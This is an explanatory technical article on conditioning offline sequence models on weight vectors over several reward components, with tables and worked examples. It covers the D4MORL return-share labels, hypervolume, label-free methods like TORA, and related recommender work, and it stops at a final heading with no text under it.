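# Conditioning offline sequence models on weights over several reward components

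## Offline sequence models, return targets and rewards with several components

An offline sequence model is a neural network that learns to control something, such as a simulated robot or a car, from a fixed log of past behaviour. It learns to imitate the logged actions, given a label for how much reward the behaviour went on to earn. If the log records several rewards separately, such as one for speed and one for saving energy, the network can also take a weight vector as input. This is a list of non-negative numbers, summing to one, that set how much each reward counts. A user can then change the trade-off during use without retraining the network. The method combines research on offline and multi-objective reinforcement learning.

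In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and a trajectory is one complete run of states, actions and rewards. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward of a trajectory. According to Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the reward function defines what the agent should do, and the learning algorithm determines how to do it.

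Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is expensive with robots and dangerous with cars or patients. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains a policy on a dataset collected once, beforehand, by a behaviour policy that the people doing the training may not know. The new policy acts in the environment only after training has ended, so during training the agent can't find out what would have happened had it acted differently. Most offline methods therefore assume the worst about unfamiliar actions or keep the new policy close to the data, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes. Sequence models stay close to the data simply because they are trained only to imitate it.

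### The decision transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model that most later ones build on. Standard algorithms learn a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from each state, and update each estimate using the estimate for the next state. The decision transformer instead treats a trajectory as a sequence, as a language model treats a sentence, and learns to predict the actions without a value function.

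Before training, a program computes the return-to-go at each step of a logged trajectory, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. A trajectory with rewards 2, 0 and 3 has returns-to-go of 5, 3 and 3. The program then arranges the trajectory as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. The transformer reads a window of the most recent steps, often 20, and a mask hides everything later than the point of prediction. At each state the transformer predicts the action, and training reduces the difference between its prediction and the logged action, using squared error for continuous actions and cross-entropy for discrete ones.

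No term in this loss favours a high return. A trajectory with a low return is still a useful training example, because it shows which actions go with a low return-to-go.

At runtime the future rewards are not yet known, so the user supplies a number in place of their sum, called the return target. Suppose the target is 5. The model receives 5 and the first state, and outputs an action. The environment returns a reward of 2 and a new state, the program subtracts 2 from the target, and the model receives 3 with the new state. This loop repeats until the trajectory ends. When Chen and colleagues varied the target, the return their model earned rose and fell closely with it. Their benchmark scores, competitive in 2021, no longer are, but the loop is still used. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that only the latest return-to-go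 affects the next action, so feeding in the whole series is redundant. Their version sends only observations and actions through the transformer and uses the latest return-to-go to guide the prediction. It outperforms the original and needs less computation.

### A plain network instead of a transformer

How much of this depends on the transformer? Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, replaced it with an ordinary feedforward network of two hidden layers. (RvS is short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning".) Their network has no memory of earlier steps. It receives the current state joined to a description of the outcome, and training maximises the log-probability of the logged action given those two things:

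sum over logged steps of log π(action | state, outcome)

In the return-conditioned version, the outcome is the average reward over the rest of the trajectory. Emmons and colleagues found that it mattered to divide by the maximum episode length even when an episode stopped early, so that the steps lost after a robot falls over count as zero reward. On a set of simulated locomotion tasks, where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, the plain network averaged 54.7 and the decision transformer 57.0. For tasks of this sort, then, conditioning accounts for most of the performance and long memory adds rather little.

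Emmons and colleagues also allow the outcome to be any function of the trajectory. They tried both average rewards and future states, and when conditioned on future states, the same network learns to reach specified states. A list of several returns is also a function of the trajectory, so extending the method to several rewards needs no new learning principle.

### What a single return target can request

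Emmons and colleagues checked how smoothly the achieved return changes with the return target. They trained on a walking task whose data came from two policies, one middling and one expert. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. They found no returns in between, as the network reproduced one group of demonstrations or the other. They ended up tuning the target separately for each task, with values from 40 to 110. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats the target as a setting that adds considerable tuning when its right value is unknown.

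Return-conditioned models have two other well-known faults. When the environment is random, a high return in the log may be due to luck, and a model asked for that return will copy the risky actions that led to it, even though they are unlikely to produce it again. The models are also bad at stitching, which means joining the good first half of one trajectory to the good second half of another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls poor stitching their central limitation.

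In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) took locomotion datasets in which the whole return arrives at the last step, kept only the top 10% of trajectories, and trained a small network to imitate them without a return input. It averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for the decision transformer, and scored higher on seven of nine datasets. They argue that the return label in such data does little more than separate good trajectories from bad ones, which a filter can do with less computation. The margin is small relative to the variation between training runs, so it is safer to conclude only that the filtered approach did no worse. The result is still a fair objection to return conditioning when there is a single reward to maximize. Filtering is harder with several rewards because the top 10% depends on how they are weighted, and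 each new weighting would require a new filter and another round of training.

A return target sets how much of the recorded reward the user requests, but it cannot change how that reward weights its components. This limit is the starting point for work on conditioning on weights. Suppose a log of car journeys records only one reward, the sum of a speed score and an energy-saving score. One journey scores 8 for speed and 2 for energy saving, another scores 2 and 8, and the log labels both with a return of 10. A user who sets the target to 10 may get either style of driving, or an awkward blend. Setting it to 6 gets a journey that is worse by the same sum.

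### Rewards with several components

The usual remedy is to write a better formula for the single reward and train again. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) criticize this approach in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, using the example of a dam. An engineer puts a large penalty on floods, a reward on electricity and a smaller penalty on unmet demand for irrigation, then trains a controller and adjusts the numbers until the result seems acceptable. This search is partly blind, because doubling the weight on electricity need not double the electricity, and a better compromise may lie among the formulas that nobody tried. Hayes and colleagues cite a clutch-control problem in which one study settled on a single formula with acceptable results, and a later study tried several and found better policies. They also object that the engineer chooses between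 floods and dry fields in advance, by guessing, when a government or the people around the lake ought to make that choice. And when people change their minds, the engineer has to retrain the controller.

The alternative is to keep the rewards separate in a multi-objective Markov decision process. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, probabilities for the starting state, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. However, its reward function returns a list of two or more component rewards at each step. Adding these lists up over a trajectory gives the vector return R = (R₁, …, Rₙ), with one total per component.

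A weight vector w = (w₁, …, wₙ) turns that list back into a single number, the weighted return:

w · R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Many papers call w a "preference". Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, brought this setting to offline sequence models. They wanted one policy, trained once on logged data, that takes w as an input and maximizes expected weighted return for any w a user supplies. They built it by extending both the decision transformer and RvS. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still conditions its policy on the state, a weight vector and a return-to-go with one entry per component. *AETDICE* (2026), which works with nonlinear goals, notes that most offline methods rely on weighted sums.

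Without weights, some outcomes have no ranking. One vector return dominates another if it is at least as high in every component and higher in at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates; from any point on it, more of one component means less of another. Suppose a car can achieve these three outcomes:

| Outcome | Speed | Energy saving | Weighted return, w = (0.2, 0.8) | w = (0.5, 0.5) | w = (0.8, 0.2) |
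|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

None of the three dominates another. A fourth outcome of (2, 2) would not be on the front, because it is worse than B on both components. The weights determine which of A, B and C is best, and B is best for every speed weight between one third and two thirds. A user who moves the speed weight from 0.4 to 0.6 should therefore see no change, even with a flawless model.

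### Hypervolume and sparsity

A weight-conditioned model produces different outcomes for different weights, so researchers evaluate the outcomes as a set. They run the model on many weight vectors, discard any outcome that another dominates, and compute two metrics on the remaining set.

Hypervolume is the size of the region that the outcomes dominate, measured from a reference point worse than all of them. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the easiest picture: draw a box from the reference point to each outcome and take the volume of the union of the boxes. With two components the volume is an area. For A, B and C and a reference point of (0, 0), it comes in three strips. Speeds from 0 to 1 have height 4, speeds from 1 to 3 have height 3, and speeds from 3 to 4 have height 1:

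1 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 11

A higher number is better, but it means little on its own, since a reference point of (−1, −1) would make it 20 for the same outcomes. Two models can be compared by this number only on the same task with the same reference point.

Sparsity measures the gaps. For each component, sort the values, square the difference between each pair of neighbours, and add up the squares; then add the components together and divide by the number of outcomes minus one. The speeds in order are 4, 3 and 1, with gaps of 1 and 2. The energy scores happen to be the same three numbers. So:

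[(1² + 2²) + (1² + 2²)] / (3 − 1) = 10 / 2 = 5

Lower is better. Take away B and the sparsity rises to 18, while the hypervolume drops to 7.

*LEMUR* (2026), which still uses sparsity and hypervolume as standard metrics, warns that a collapsed front can score well on sparsity, so the two must be read together. For example, the nearly identical outcomes (3, 3) and (3.1, 2.9) offer the user almost no choice, yet their sparsity is 0.02, far better than 5. Their hypervolume of 9.29 reflects the loss, though rather mildly, and hypervolume is also an incomplete measure of whether a model follows the weights.

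### Two questions about the weights

In principle, a weight vector lets a user choose among a range of rewards at runtime, whereas a single return target could only request more or less of one fixed reward. In practice, the choice may be narrower, because the model still imitates its training data. In the walking experiment, the input changed smoothly but the model jumped between the two behaviours in the data. The choice also depends on the formula that combines the reward components, and a weighted sum is only one way to express a preference.

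The other question is whether conditioning on weights reduces misspecification or moves the problem into the choice and measurement of the components. Misspecification is a difference between the reward somebody wrote down and what the designer or user wants. Hayes and colleagues give a hopeful example in which a robot has smashed a vase instead of swerving. With a single reward, the robot can report only that swerving was worth 3.451 less. With separate components, it could report that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then see whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or weighed it too heavily, and a user can correct a wrong weight on the spot. But somebody still had to choose damage and collisions as the components and decide how to measure them. If the log has no component for frightening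 the dog, no setting of the weights can specify that the robot should avoid it.

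## Where the weight label on each training trajectory comes from

A model learns what a weight vector means from the training trajectories labeled with it. If a trajectory is labeled (0.7, 0.3), the model learns to imitate it when a user requests those weights. Ordinary logs don't include these labels, so researchers have to add them. The standard method for doing so gives the weights a different meaning from the one they have in the formula for weighted return.

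### The D4MORL dataset

Zhu and colleagues built the usual benchmark, D4MORL, alongside their models. It covers six simulated robot tasks, five with two component rewards and one with three. Each task has data at two skill levels and with three spreads of weights. Each combination of task, skill level and spread has 50,000 trajectories of up to 500 steps, for 1.8 million trajectories in total.

The behaviour policies come from PGMORL, an evolutionary algorithm that Xu, Tian and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*. PGMORL produces a collection of policies, each suited to a different trade-off. The collection has about 70 policies for MO-Ant, a robot rewarded for distance in two perpendicular directions, and 2,445 for the hopper with three reward components.

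In the expert data, the chosen policy acts undisturbed but may still be suboptimal. According to *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025), PGMORL is prone to local optima, so datasets built from it often contain suboptimal trajectories.

The amateur data adds noise to the same policies, and Zhu and colleagues describe the noise inconsistently. Their main text gives each action a 65% chance of a random disturbance, while a sentence in the appendix gives it 35%. The formula in the appendix agrees with the main text:

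- with probability 0.35, the robot takes the expert action;
- with probability 0.65, it takes the expert action multiplied by a random number between 0.35 and 1.65.

The multiplier averages 1 and is never negative, so an amateur robot pushes its joints in the right direction but often with the wrong force. The exception is MO-Swimmer, where 35% of actions are completely random and the other 65% are scaled expert actions. The noise lowers the hypervolume of the behaviour policies by 35% on MO-Swimmer but by only 2% on MO-HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The amateur hopper tends to fall over, and its trajectories last 388 steps on average instead of 500.

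For the widest of the three spreads, Zhu and colleagues sample weight vectors uniformly from the range they consider achievable. The other two spreads use Dirichlet distributions, which generate random vectors that sum to one. Their parameters are so large, mostly in the hundreds of thousands, that each sample almost equals the parameters divided by their sum. With two components, the narrow spread therefore keeps each weight between about one third and two thirds. The medium spread can produce any weight, but about half of its samples fall in that same middle third before Zhu and colleagues remove any weights outside the achievable range.

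*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports the range of weights that occur in the labels. It also counts the trajectories that no other trajectory in the same data dominates.

| Task | Component rewards | Range of the first component's weight | Undominated trajectories, expert / amateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Ant | distance along x, distance along y | 0.24–0.70 | 102 / 65 |
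| MO-HalfCheetah | speed, energy saving | 0.17–0.62 | 1,547 / 459 |
| MO-Hopper | running, jumping | 0.32–0.56 | 223 / 52 |
| MO-Walker2d | speed, energy saving | 0.17–0.74 | 2,055 / 411 |
| MO-Swimmer | speed, energy saving | 0.08–0.91 | 1,475 / 58 |
| MO-Hopper-3obj | running, jumping, energy saving | 0.15–0.61 | 8,945 / 1,925 |

The counts are small compared with 50,000, but that doesn't mean the remaining trajectories are bad. Starting states vary at random, so two runs of the same excellent policy earn slightly different returns, and one run can narrowly dominate the other. The ranges matter more, because a user can request a weight that no training label contains, such as 0.8 for running on MO-Hopper.

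### Return shares as labels

The main text of Zhu and colleagues' paper says that each policy in the collection has its own weight vector, and that a newly sampled vector goes to the policy with the closest one. A reader would naturally take this to be the vector the policy was trained to maximize. The appendix describes something else. For each policy, Zhu and colleagues take the expected return on each component, without any weighting, and divide it by the sum over all components. The result is the policy's return shares:

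share of component i = Gᵢ / (G₁ + … + Gₙ)

Here Gᵢ is the policy's expected return on component i. To collect a trajectory, the program samples a weight vector, finds the policy whose return shares are closest to that vector in Euclidean distance, and runs that policy. It then stores the sampled vector as the trajectory's label.

Suppose one policy earns 600 for speed and 1,400 for energy saving, and a second earns 1,000 for each. Speed then makes up 0.3 of the first policy's total reward and 0.5 of the second's. If the program samples the weights (0.42, 0.58), it runs the second policy, because 0.42 is closer to 0.5 than to 0.3, and labels the trajectory (0.42, 0.58). MO-Ant has about 70 policies for 50,000 trajectories, so each policy produces about 700 trajectories on average, all with slightly different labels.

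So the label (0.7, 0.3) marks a trajectory whose returns are in a ratio of roughly 7 to 3. It does not mean that the trajectory earns the highest weighted return under those weights, although the model's stated goal is to maximize that return. Choosing the nearest return share and maximizing the weighted return sometimes give nearly the same results. Among the outcomes A, B and C in the previous section, the first rule switches from A to B at a speed weight of 0.35, and the second switches at one third. The two rules agree exactly if the front is a quarter circle around the origin.

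They disagree once the front is stretched. Suppose a robot can achieve any speed return of 2 cos t together with an energy return of sin t, for t between 0 and 90 degrees. This front is a quarter of an ellipse, twice as long in speed as in energy saving. With equal weights, the weighted return is

0.5 × 2 cos t + 0.5 × sin t

The weighted return is highest, at 1.12, where tan t = ½ and the returns are (1.79, 0.45). Equal return shares require 2 cos t = sin t, so tan t = 2 and the returns are (0.89, 0.89). Their weighted return is 0.89, 20% lower.

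| Weights (speed, energy) | Returns with the highest weighted return | Returns with matching shares | Loss in weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.89, 0.89) | (0.25, 0.99) | 6% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1.79, 0.45) | (0.89, 0.89) | 20% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (1.98, 0.12) | (1.79, 0.45) | 6% |

On this front, the loss is largest at equal weights and zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A model that imitated its labels perfectly would give a user who asked for equal weights the outcome (0.89, 0.89). Some users would be happy with that, since "equal weights" can reasonably mean equal amounts of each reward. But in a weighted return the weights are rates of exchange, and a user who reads them that way would be misled. Hypervolume barely reflects this problem, because both rules trace out the whole front as the speed weight moves from 0 to 1 and so give practically the same score.

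A change of units also moves the weight in opposite directions under the two meanings. Suppose the dataset records speed in units twice as large, so that every speed return is halved. The outcome (0.89, 0.89) becomes (0.45, 0.89), and its speed share falls from one half to one third, although the robot's behaviour is the same. A user who wants to keep the old weighted objective must raise the speed weight from one half to two thirds. *A distributional view on multi-objective policy optimization* (2020) points out that components often differ in units and scale, which makes it hard for practitioners to state numerical preferences. With return-share labels, they would also have to know which way to adjust the numbers.

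Adding a constant to a component also changes its share. On MO-HalfCheetah, the reward formula gives a robot that stands still 1 point per step for speed and 5 for energy saving, and each includes a fixed bonus of 1 for surviving. The robot's speed share is 1/6, or 0.1667, and the lowest speed weight in the labels is 0.1668. Without the bonus, the same robot would get 0 and 4, and its label would be (0, 1). The bonus doesn't change which full-length trajectory has the highest weighted return, because it adds the same amount to all of them.

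This also explains why Zhu and colleagues leave the weight vector "100% running, 0% jumping" out of the MO-Hopper dataset. They consider it not achievable because the hopper cannot run without leaving the floor. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication of another offline method, repeats this explanation for why the spread of labels differs between tasks. 100% running is impossible as an outcome ratio, but it is an ordinary weighted objective, under which the robot should run as well as it can and jump only as much as running requires.

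The labels are less reliable in the amateur data because noise changes a trajectory's rewards, but the program still stores the sampled weight vector. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy* notes that noisy and suboptimal trajectories weaken the match between weights and behaviour, so it trains its model first on all the available trajectories and then on only those from the two best fronts in the data. For MO-Ant, this leaves 264 expert trajectories. The second stage raised hypervolume in 11 of 12 tests on expert data, usually by less than 5%. It removes poor trajectories, but the labels on the rest are still the sampled weights.

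The same model also accepts requests in words, and a program writes the training descriptions from the numerical labels. It turns (0.5, 0.5) into a balanced trade-off between speed and energy efficiency, and (0.8, 0.2) into a strong priority on speed. In the training data, these phrases describe return shares, even though they sound like statements about what matters to the user. The verbal labels therefore add no information about anyone's priorities and make the ambiguity harder to notice.

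### Estimating the weights when nobody recorded them

D4MORL has labels because its makers could choose which policy to run. In a log from human drivers or an old factory controller, nobody knows what trade-off the behaviour policy was making. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it from the returns. They divide a trajectory's vector return by the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

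ŵ = R / (|R₁| + … + |Rₙ|)

A trajectory that earned 600 for speed and 200 for energy saving gets the estimated weights (0.75, 0.25). When all the returns are positive, each weight is that component's share of the trajectory's total return. Lin and colleagues justify the estimate by citing earlier research, which found that a policy's weights and returns are often strongly correlated.

The estimate can hardly be far off on D4MORL, because Zhu and colleagues matched policies to labels by return share. Good results there are therefore weak evidence that the method would recover the priorities behind a real log. On the elliptical front, a driver who weighed speed and energy saving equally and drove perfectly would get an estimate of (0.8, 0.2) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

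Lin and colleagues need the estimate because their method, unlike a sequence model, learns a value function and trains a policy to choose actions of high estimated value, with a penalty for departing from the logged actions. When the log has several reward components, this penalty can pull the policy towards the wrong actions. Suppose half the drivers in a log wanted speed and set the throttle to 0.9, and the other half wanted to save fuel and set it to 0.1. A policy for a user who cares only about speed should imitate the fast drivers, but a squared-error penalty over the whole log pulls it towards 0.5, which no driver used. Lin and colleagues call the misleading examples preference-inconsistent demonstrations.

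Lin and colleagues trained two policies on the amateur data for MO-Ant and the expert data for MO-Hopper, one with all the weight on the first component and one with all of it on the second. When they used all the trajectories, the two policies earned very similar returns despite their opposite weights, and both did worse than the behaviour policies. Performance gradually improved as they kept only the trajectories whose weights were closest to the target, from 80% of the data down to 20%. Weakening the penalty did not help, and sometimes made the value estimates diverge because the policy took actions that the data did not cover.

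They offer two remedies. One is a filter, which keeps a trajectory for a target vector w only if its estimated weights point in a similar direction:

1 − cos(w, ŵ) ≤ 2θ

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and θ sets the tolerance. At θ = 1 the filter keeps everything, and at θ = 0 it keeps only exact matches. Exact matches would be rare if the program picked a target vector first, so it picks a logged step and then a target vector that the filter allows for that step's trajectory. At θ = 0 the only such vector is the trajectory's own estimate, so the filter discards no data and amounts to labelling every trajectory with its return shares.

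The other remedy is a policy network that can represent several distinct behaviours without averaging them. The most successful was a diffusion model, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Lin and colleagues measured hypervolume with and without the filter, and on the amateur data they found:

| Task (unit of hypervolume) | Squared error, all data | Squared error, filtered | Diffusion, all data | Diffusion, filtered |
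|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Ant (10⁶) | 3.78 | 5.49 | 6.15 | 6.13 |
| MO-Swimmer (10⁴) | 0.75 | 3.02 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| MO-HalfCheetah (10⁶) | 3.54 | 5.75 | 5.72 | 5.69 |
| MO-Hopper (10⁷) | 1.55 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 1.84 |
| MO-Walker2d (10⁶) | 2.63 | 4.99 | 4.73 | 4.95 |

With squared error, the filter made a large difference, quadrupling the hypervolume on MO-Swimmer. The unfiltered policies had sparsity close to zero on most of these tasks, which here indicates that the front had collapsed and the robot behaved much the same whatever the weights.

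On the amateur data, Lin and colleagues' figures show that filtering slightly lowered the diffusion model's hypervolume on four of the five tasks, although they write that it slightly improves the results. They left it off for this case in their main experiments. On the expert data, filtering helped the diffusion model on every task, and on MO-Hopper it raised hypervolume from 0.96 to 1.46. So an expressive network reduces, but does not remove, the need for labels that separate the trajectories.

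Lin and colleagues also added the filter to conservative Q-learning, which has no imitation penalty and lowers the estimated value of actions that the data does not support. Hypervolume rose in seven of ten comparisons, but fell from 1.71 to 1.45 on the expert data for MO-Hopper.

The diffusion version of Lin and colleagues' method never reads the stored labels, but it beat Zhu and colleagues' weight-conditioned feedforward network on four of the five amateur tasks. On the expert data it won on only two. The comparison somewhat favors Lin and colleagues' method because it runs 30 trajectories in the environment for each weight vector to tune the strength of the imitation penalty, which a strictly offline method can't do.

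A weight-conditioned sequence model avoids much of this trouble because it trains on each trajectory only under that trajectory's own label, as the filter does at θ = 0. But how well this works depends on the quality of the labels. If the fast drivers and the economical drivers both had the label (0.5, 0.5), and nothing else in the input distinguished them, a model trained with squared error would again output a throttle of 0.5.

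### Training without weight labels

*AETDICE* notes that most offline methods with several rewards need weight vectors as an explicit input during training or evaluation. *TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) objects that data with weight labels is expensive to collect and unintuitive to produce. People are rarely clear or consistent enough to give the exact weights behind their past actions, especially when their preferences are vague or depend on the situation. D4MORL avoids this difficulty only because no person had to supply its labels.

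TORA ("Train Once, Realign Anytime") replaces the weight label with comparisons. It draws random pairs of trajectory segments from the dataset and, for each reward component, marks the segment that earned more. Suppose one segment earned 40 for speed and 90 for energy saving, and another earned 55 and 60. TORA marks the second as better on speed and the first as better on energy saving, but doesn't mark either as better overall.

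Li and colleagues first train one diffusion model on the whole dataset, without any reward information. They then fine-tune a copy of it for each reward component with direct preference optimization, a method first developed for language models. This method raises the probability of the preferred segment in each pair relative to the other, while keeping the copy close to the original model. The program uses the user's weights only at runtime, when it combines the copies.

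These comparisons avoid the problem with units. Recording speed in metres instead of kilometres does not change which of two segments was faster, and adding the same constant to both has no effect either. But the comparisons discard the size of the difference. A speed return of 41 against 40 produces the same label as 400 against 40. The method also still depends on the recorded rewards, because the program compares segments by summing their rewards.

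On the expert data for four tasks with two components, TORA's hypervolumes come within about 3% of those that Zhu and colleagues report for their weight-conditioned feedforward network, and TORA is slightly ahead on MO-Walker2d. Li and colleagues found that TORA did slightly worse on MO-Ant than a diffusion model trained with weights. They suggest that the diffusion model benefits from test weights that are close or even identical to its training weights. Weight labels are evidently not needed to produce a good range of outcomes on these tasks. But that range does not guarantee that each weight vector leads to the right outcome, and TORA has no training example of what a weight of 0.5 should do.

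## How the weight vector enters the model

The simplest way to use a weight vector is to append it to the network's other inputs. Zhu and colleagues do this in both of their models. MODT(P) extends the decision transformer, and MORvS(P) extends the plain feedforward network. The P stands for "preference", their word for the weights. Other models take the desired returns but not the weights, or use the weights outside the networks to mix their outputs.

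### Joining the weights to every input

MORvS(P) still uses only the current step. Its input combines the weight vector with the state and the average remaining reward, which now has one entry per component.

MODT(P) reads the last 20 steps. Each step has three tokens, the items that a transformer reads in sequence, which makes 60 in all. The program appends the weight vector w to every one of them:

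(state, w), (action, w), (return-to-go, w)

A single layer turns each of these lists into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers, and the transformer predicts the next action from the embeddings. Both models minimize the squared error between the predicted and the logged action, so the weights influence the models only as far as they help predict the logged action.

The return-to-go is also a vector, and Zhu and colleagues multiply each entry by its weight before the network receives it. If a trajectory labeled with weights (0.3, 0.7) has 600 still to earn for speed and 1,400 for energy saving, the entries become 180 and 980, leaving aside any rescaling. Zhu and colleagues found that this made training slightly more stable. But a component with zero weight always has a zero entry, so the user can't request a particular return for it.

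Zhu and colleagues tried four ways of feeding the weights to the transformer:

1. The weight vector is a token of its own, with its own embedding layer.
2. The weight vector has its own embedding, which the program joins to the embeddings of the state, action and return.
3. The same as 2, with another layer after the joining.
4. The program joins the raw weights to the raw state, action and return before any layer.

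They chose the fourth because it performed best in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. With a separate token, the model tended to ignore the weights, and its actions correlated only weakly with them.

They don't explain why, but the training task suggests a reason. The weight label stays the same for a whole trajectory and can mostly be inferred from the other tokens. The returns-to-go are in roughly the same ratio as the weights, and 20 steps of past actions show whether the robot is sprinting or saving energy. A model can therefore predict the next action well without the weight token, so training does little to make it attend to that token. If the weights are concatenated to every token, the model doesn't have to attend to a separate token to get them. Because the first layer is linear, this concatenation is equivalent to adding a learned weight embedding to each state,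 action and return embedding. The network could still learn to ignore the weights, but it no longer does so by default.

### What the weights add to the returns

Zhu and colleagues also trained both models without the weight input. These versions evidently received one return-to-go per component. The main text describes their input as a single weighted return, but the appendix lists the same scores under vector returns. These versions can still respond to a user's weights because the program uses the weights to choose the return target.

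The table gives hypervolume on the expert data. The "weights only" column shows results for an imitation model that receives the state and the weights but no return.

| Task (unit) | Weights only | MORvS, returns only | MORvS(P), both | MODT, returns only | MODT(P), both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Ant (10⁶) | 4.88 | 5.52 | 6.41 | 5.52 | 6.21 |
| MO-HalfCheetah (10⁶) | 5.54 | 4.19 | 5.78 | 5.59 | 5.73 |
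| MO-Hopper (10⁷) | 1.23 | 1.73 | 2.02 | 1.68 | 2.00 |
| MO-Hopper-3obj (10¹⁰) | 2.29 | 2.53 | 3.42 | 1.05 | 3.38 |
| MO-Swimmer (10⁴) | 3.21 | 3.19 | 3.24 | 2.49 | 3.15 |
| MO-Walker2d (10⁶) | 3.74 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 0.65 | 4.89 |

Adding the weights helped every time, but the size of the gain varied widely. For MORvS, the gain was large on MO-HalfCheetah and almost nothing on MO-Walker2d. The MO-HalfCheetah results without weights also varied a lot between training runs. On MO-Walker2d, the transformer collapsed without the weights. Missing information can't be the whole cause of that collapse, since the feedforward network reached 5.10 with the same kind of returns.

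On the amateur data, adding the weights lowered hypervolume in three of twelve comparisons. The clearest case is MORvS on MO-Swimmer, where it fell from 2.93 to 2.79. This may be because the match between labels and behaviour is noisier in that data.

A second test replaced the vector return-to-go with a single weighted return, on the expert data for MO-HalfCheetah:

| Model | Vector return-to-go | Single weighted return-to-go |
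|---|---|---|
| MODT(P) | 5.73 | 5.70 |
| MORvS(P) | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| MODT | 5.59 | 4.43 |
| MORvS | 4.19 | 2.89 |

Whether the return is a vector or a weighted sum hardly matters when the model receives the weights as an input, but it matters a great deal when the model doesn't. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the vector return conveys information about the weights, which the way the dataset was built explains. Suppose one trajectory has the label (0.3, 0.7) and returns of 600 and 1,400, and another has the label (0.7, 0.3) and returns of 1,400 and 600. Both have a weighted return of 1,160, so a model that receives only this number can't tell them apart, while one that receives both returns can infer the label from their ratio.

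In D4MORL, the weights and the vector return carry nearly the same information. A high hypervolume therefore doesn't show that a model uses its weight input, because the model may be following the return target instead. The training data contains few cases where the two conflict. If a user raises the weight on speed but keeps a return target that favors energy efficiency, nothing in training determines which input the model should follow.

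### Requesting returns without weights

If the vector return carries so much of the information, a model might not need the weights. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) describes a model without them, whose inputs are the state, the vector return the user wants and the number of steps in which to earn it. After each step, the program subtracts that step's rewards from the desired return and reduces the number of steps by one.

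The network turns the state into 64 numbers between 0 and 1, does the same for the desired return and horizon, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the request rescales every feature of the state. Reymond and colleagues cite earlier research which found that networks make better use of a conditioning input when it is multiplied in this way. Poor use of the input was the difficulty with the separate weight token. The actions are discrete, so training treats the choice of action as classification and minimizes cross-entropy.

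Their training examples need only the recorded rewards, with no weight labels. The user doesn't have to choose weights either, and can pick from the outcomes the model has found. In Deep Sea Treasure, a small test problem where a submarine trades fuel against the value of the treasure it reaches, the network recovered all ten points on the Pareto front. A method that trains a separate policy for each weighting found only the two ends of the front, though its hypervolume was just 2% lower.

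The network collects its own data, starting from random behaviour, so its results are not direct evidence about training on fixed logs. It repeatedly takes one of the best returns so far, raises the target for one component slightly, and adds the resulting trajectory to its dataset. Offline training can't use new trajectories to check whether a target is achievable.

*Future-Conditioned Recommendations with Multi-Objective Controllable Decision Transformer* (Gao, Huang et al., 2025) applies the same idea offline to recommending films and other items. Its model, MocDT, takes desired values for several objectives over the next few recommendations, such as the sum of the user's ratings and the diversity of the list. One encoder processes the objectives, and another network combines the result with the user's features and history into a "control signal", which replaces the return-to-go. MocDT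 has no weight vector, so a user who cares more about diversity asks for a higher diversity value.

Diversity is a property of a whole list, so it can't be assigned to a single recommendation. Gao and colleagues compute it by comparing each item's categories with those of the items before it, then averaging over the window. This is more flexible than a return-to-go, which requires a summable reward at each step.

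They also use Bayes' rule to show what conditional imitation can achieve. Let π_β(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and let c be the request. Leaving out the earlier history, a perfectly trained model chooses actions with probability

π(a | s, c) = π_β(a | s) × P(c | s, a) / P(c | s)

The last fraction is the factor by which taking action a multiplies the chance of the requested outcome. Suppose 10% of the recommendations in a log are documentaries and 90% are comedies. A varied list follows 60% of the documentaries and 20% of the comedies, or 24% of all recommendations. A user who asks for variety gets a documentary with probability 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.24, or 25%. If the log contained no documentaries, this probability would be zero for any request.

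The same limit applies when c is a weight vector. Gao and colleagues try to relax it by adding artificial continuations to the log. They build these from items the user has already rated, using the highest-rated items for some, the most varied for others and random items for the rest. This assumes that users would have given the same ratings if they had seen the items in a different order, which is doubtful for a method meant to account for boredom.

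### Generating a plan from weights and returns

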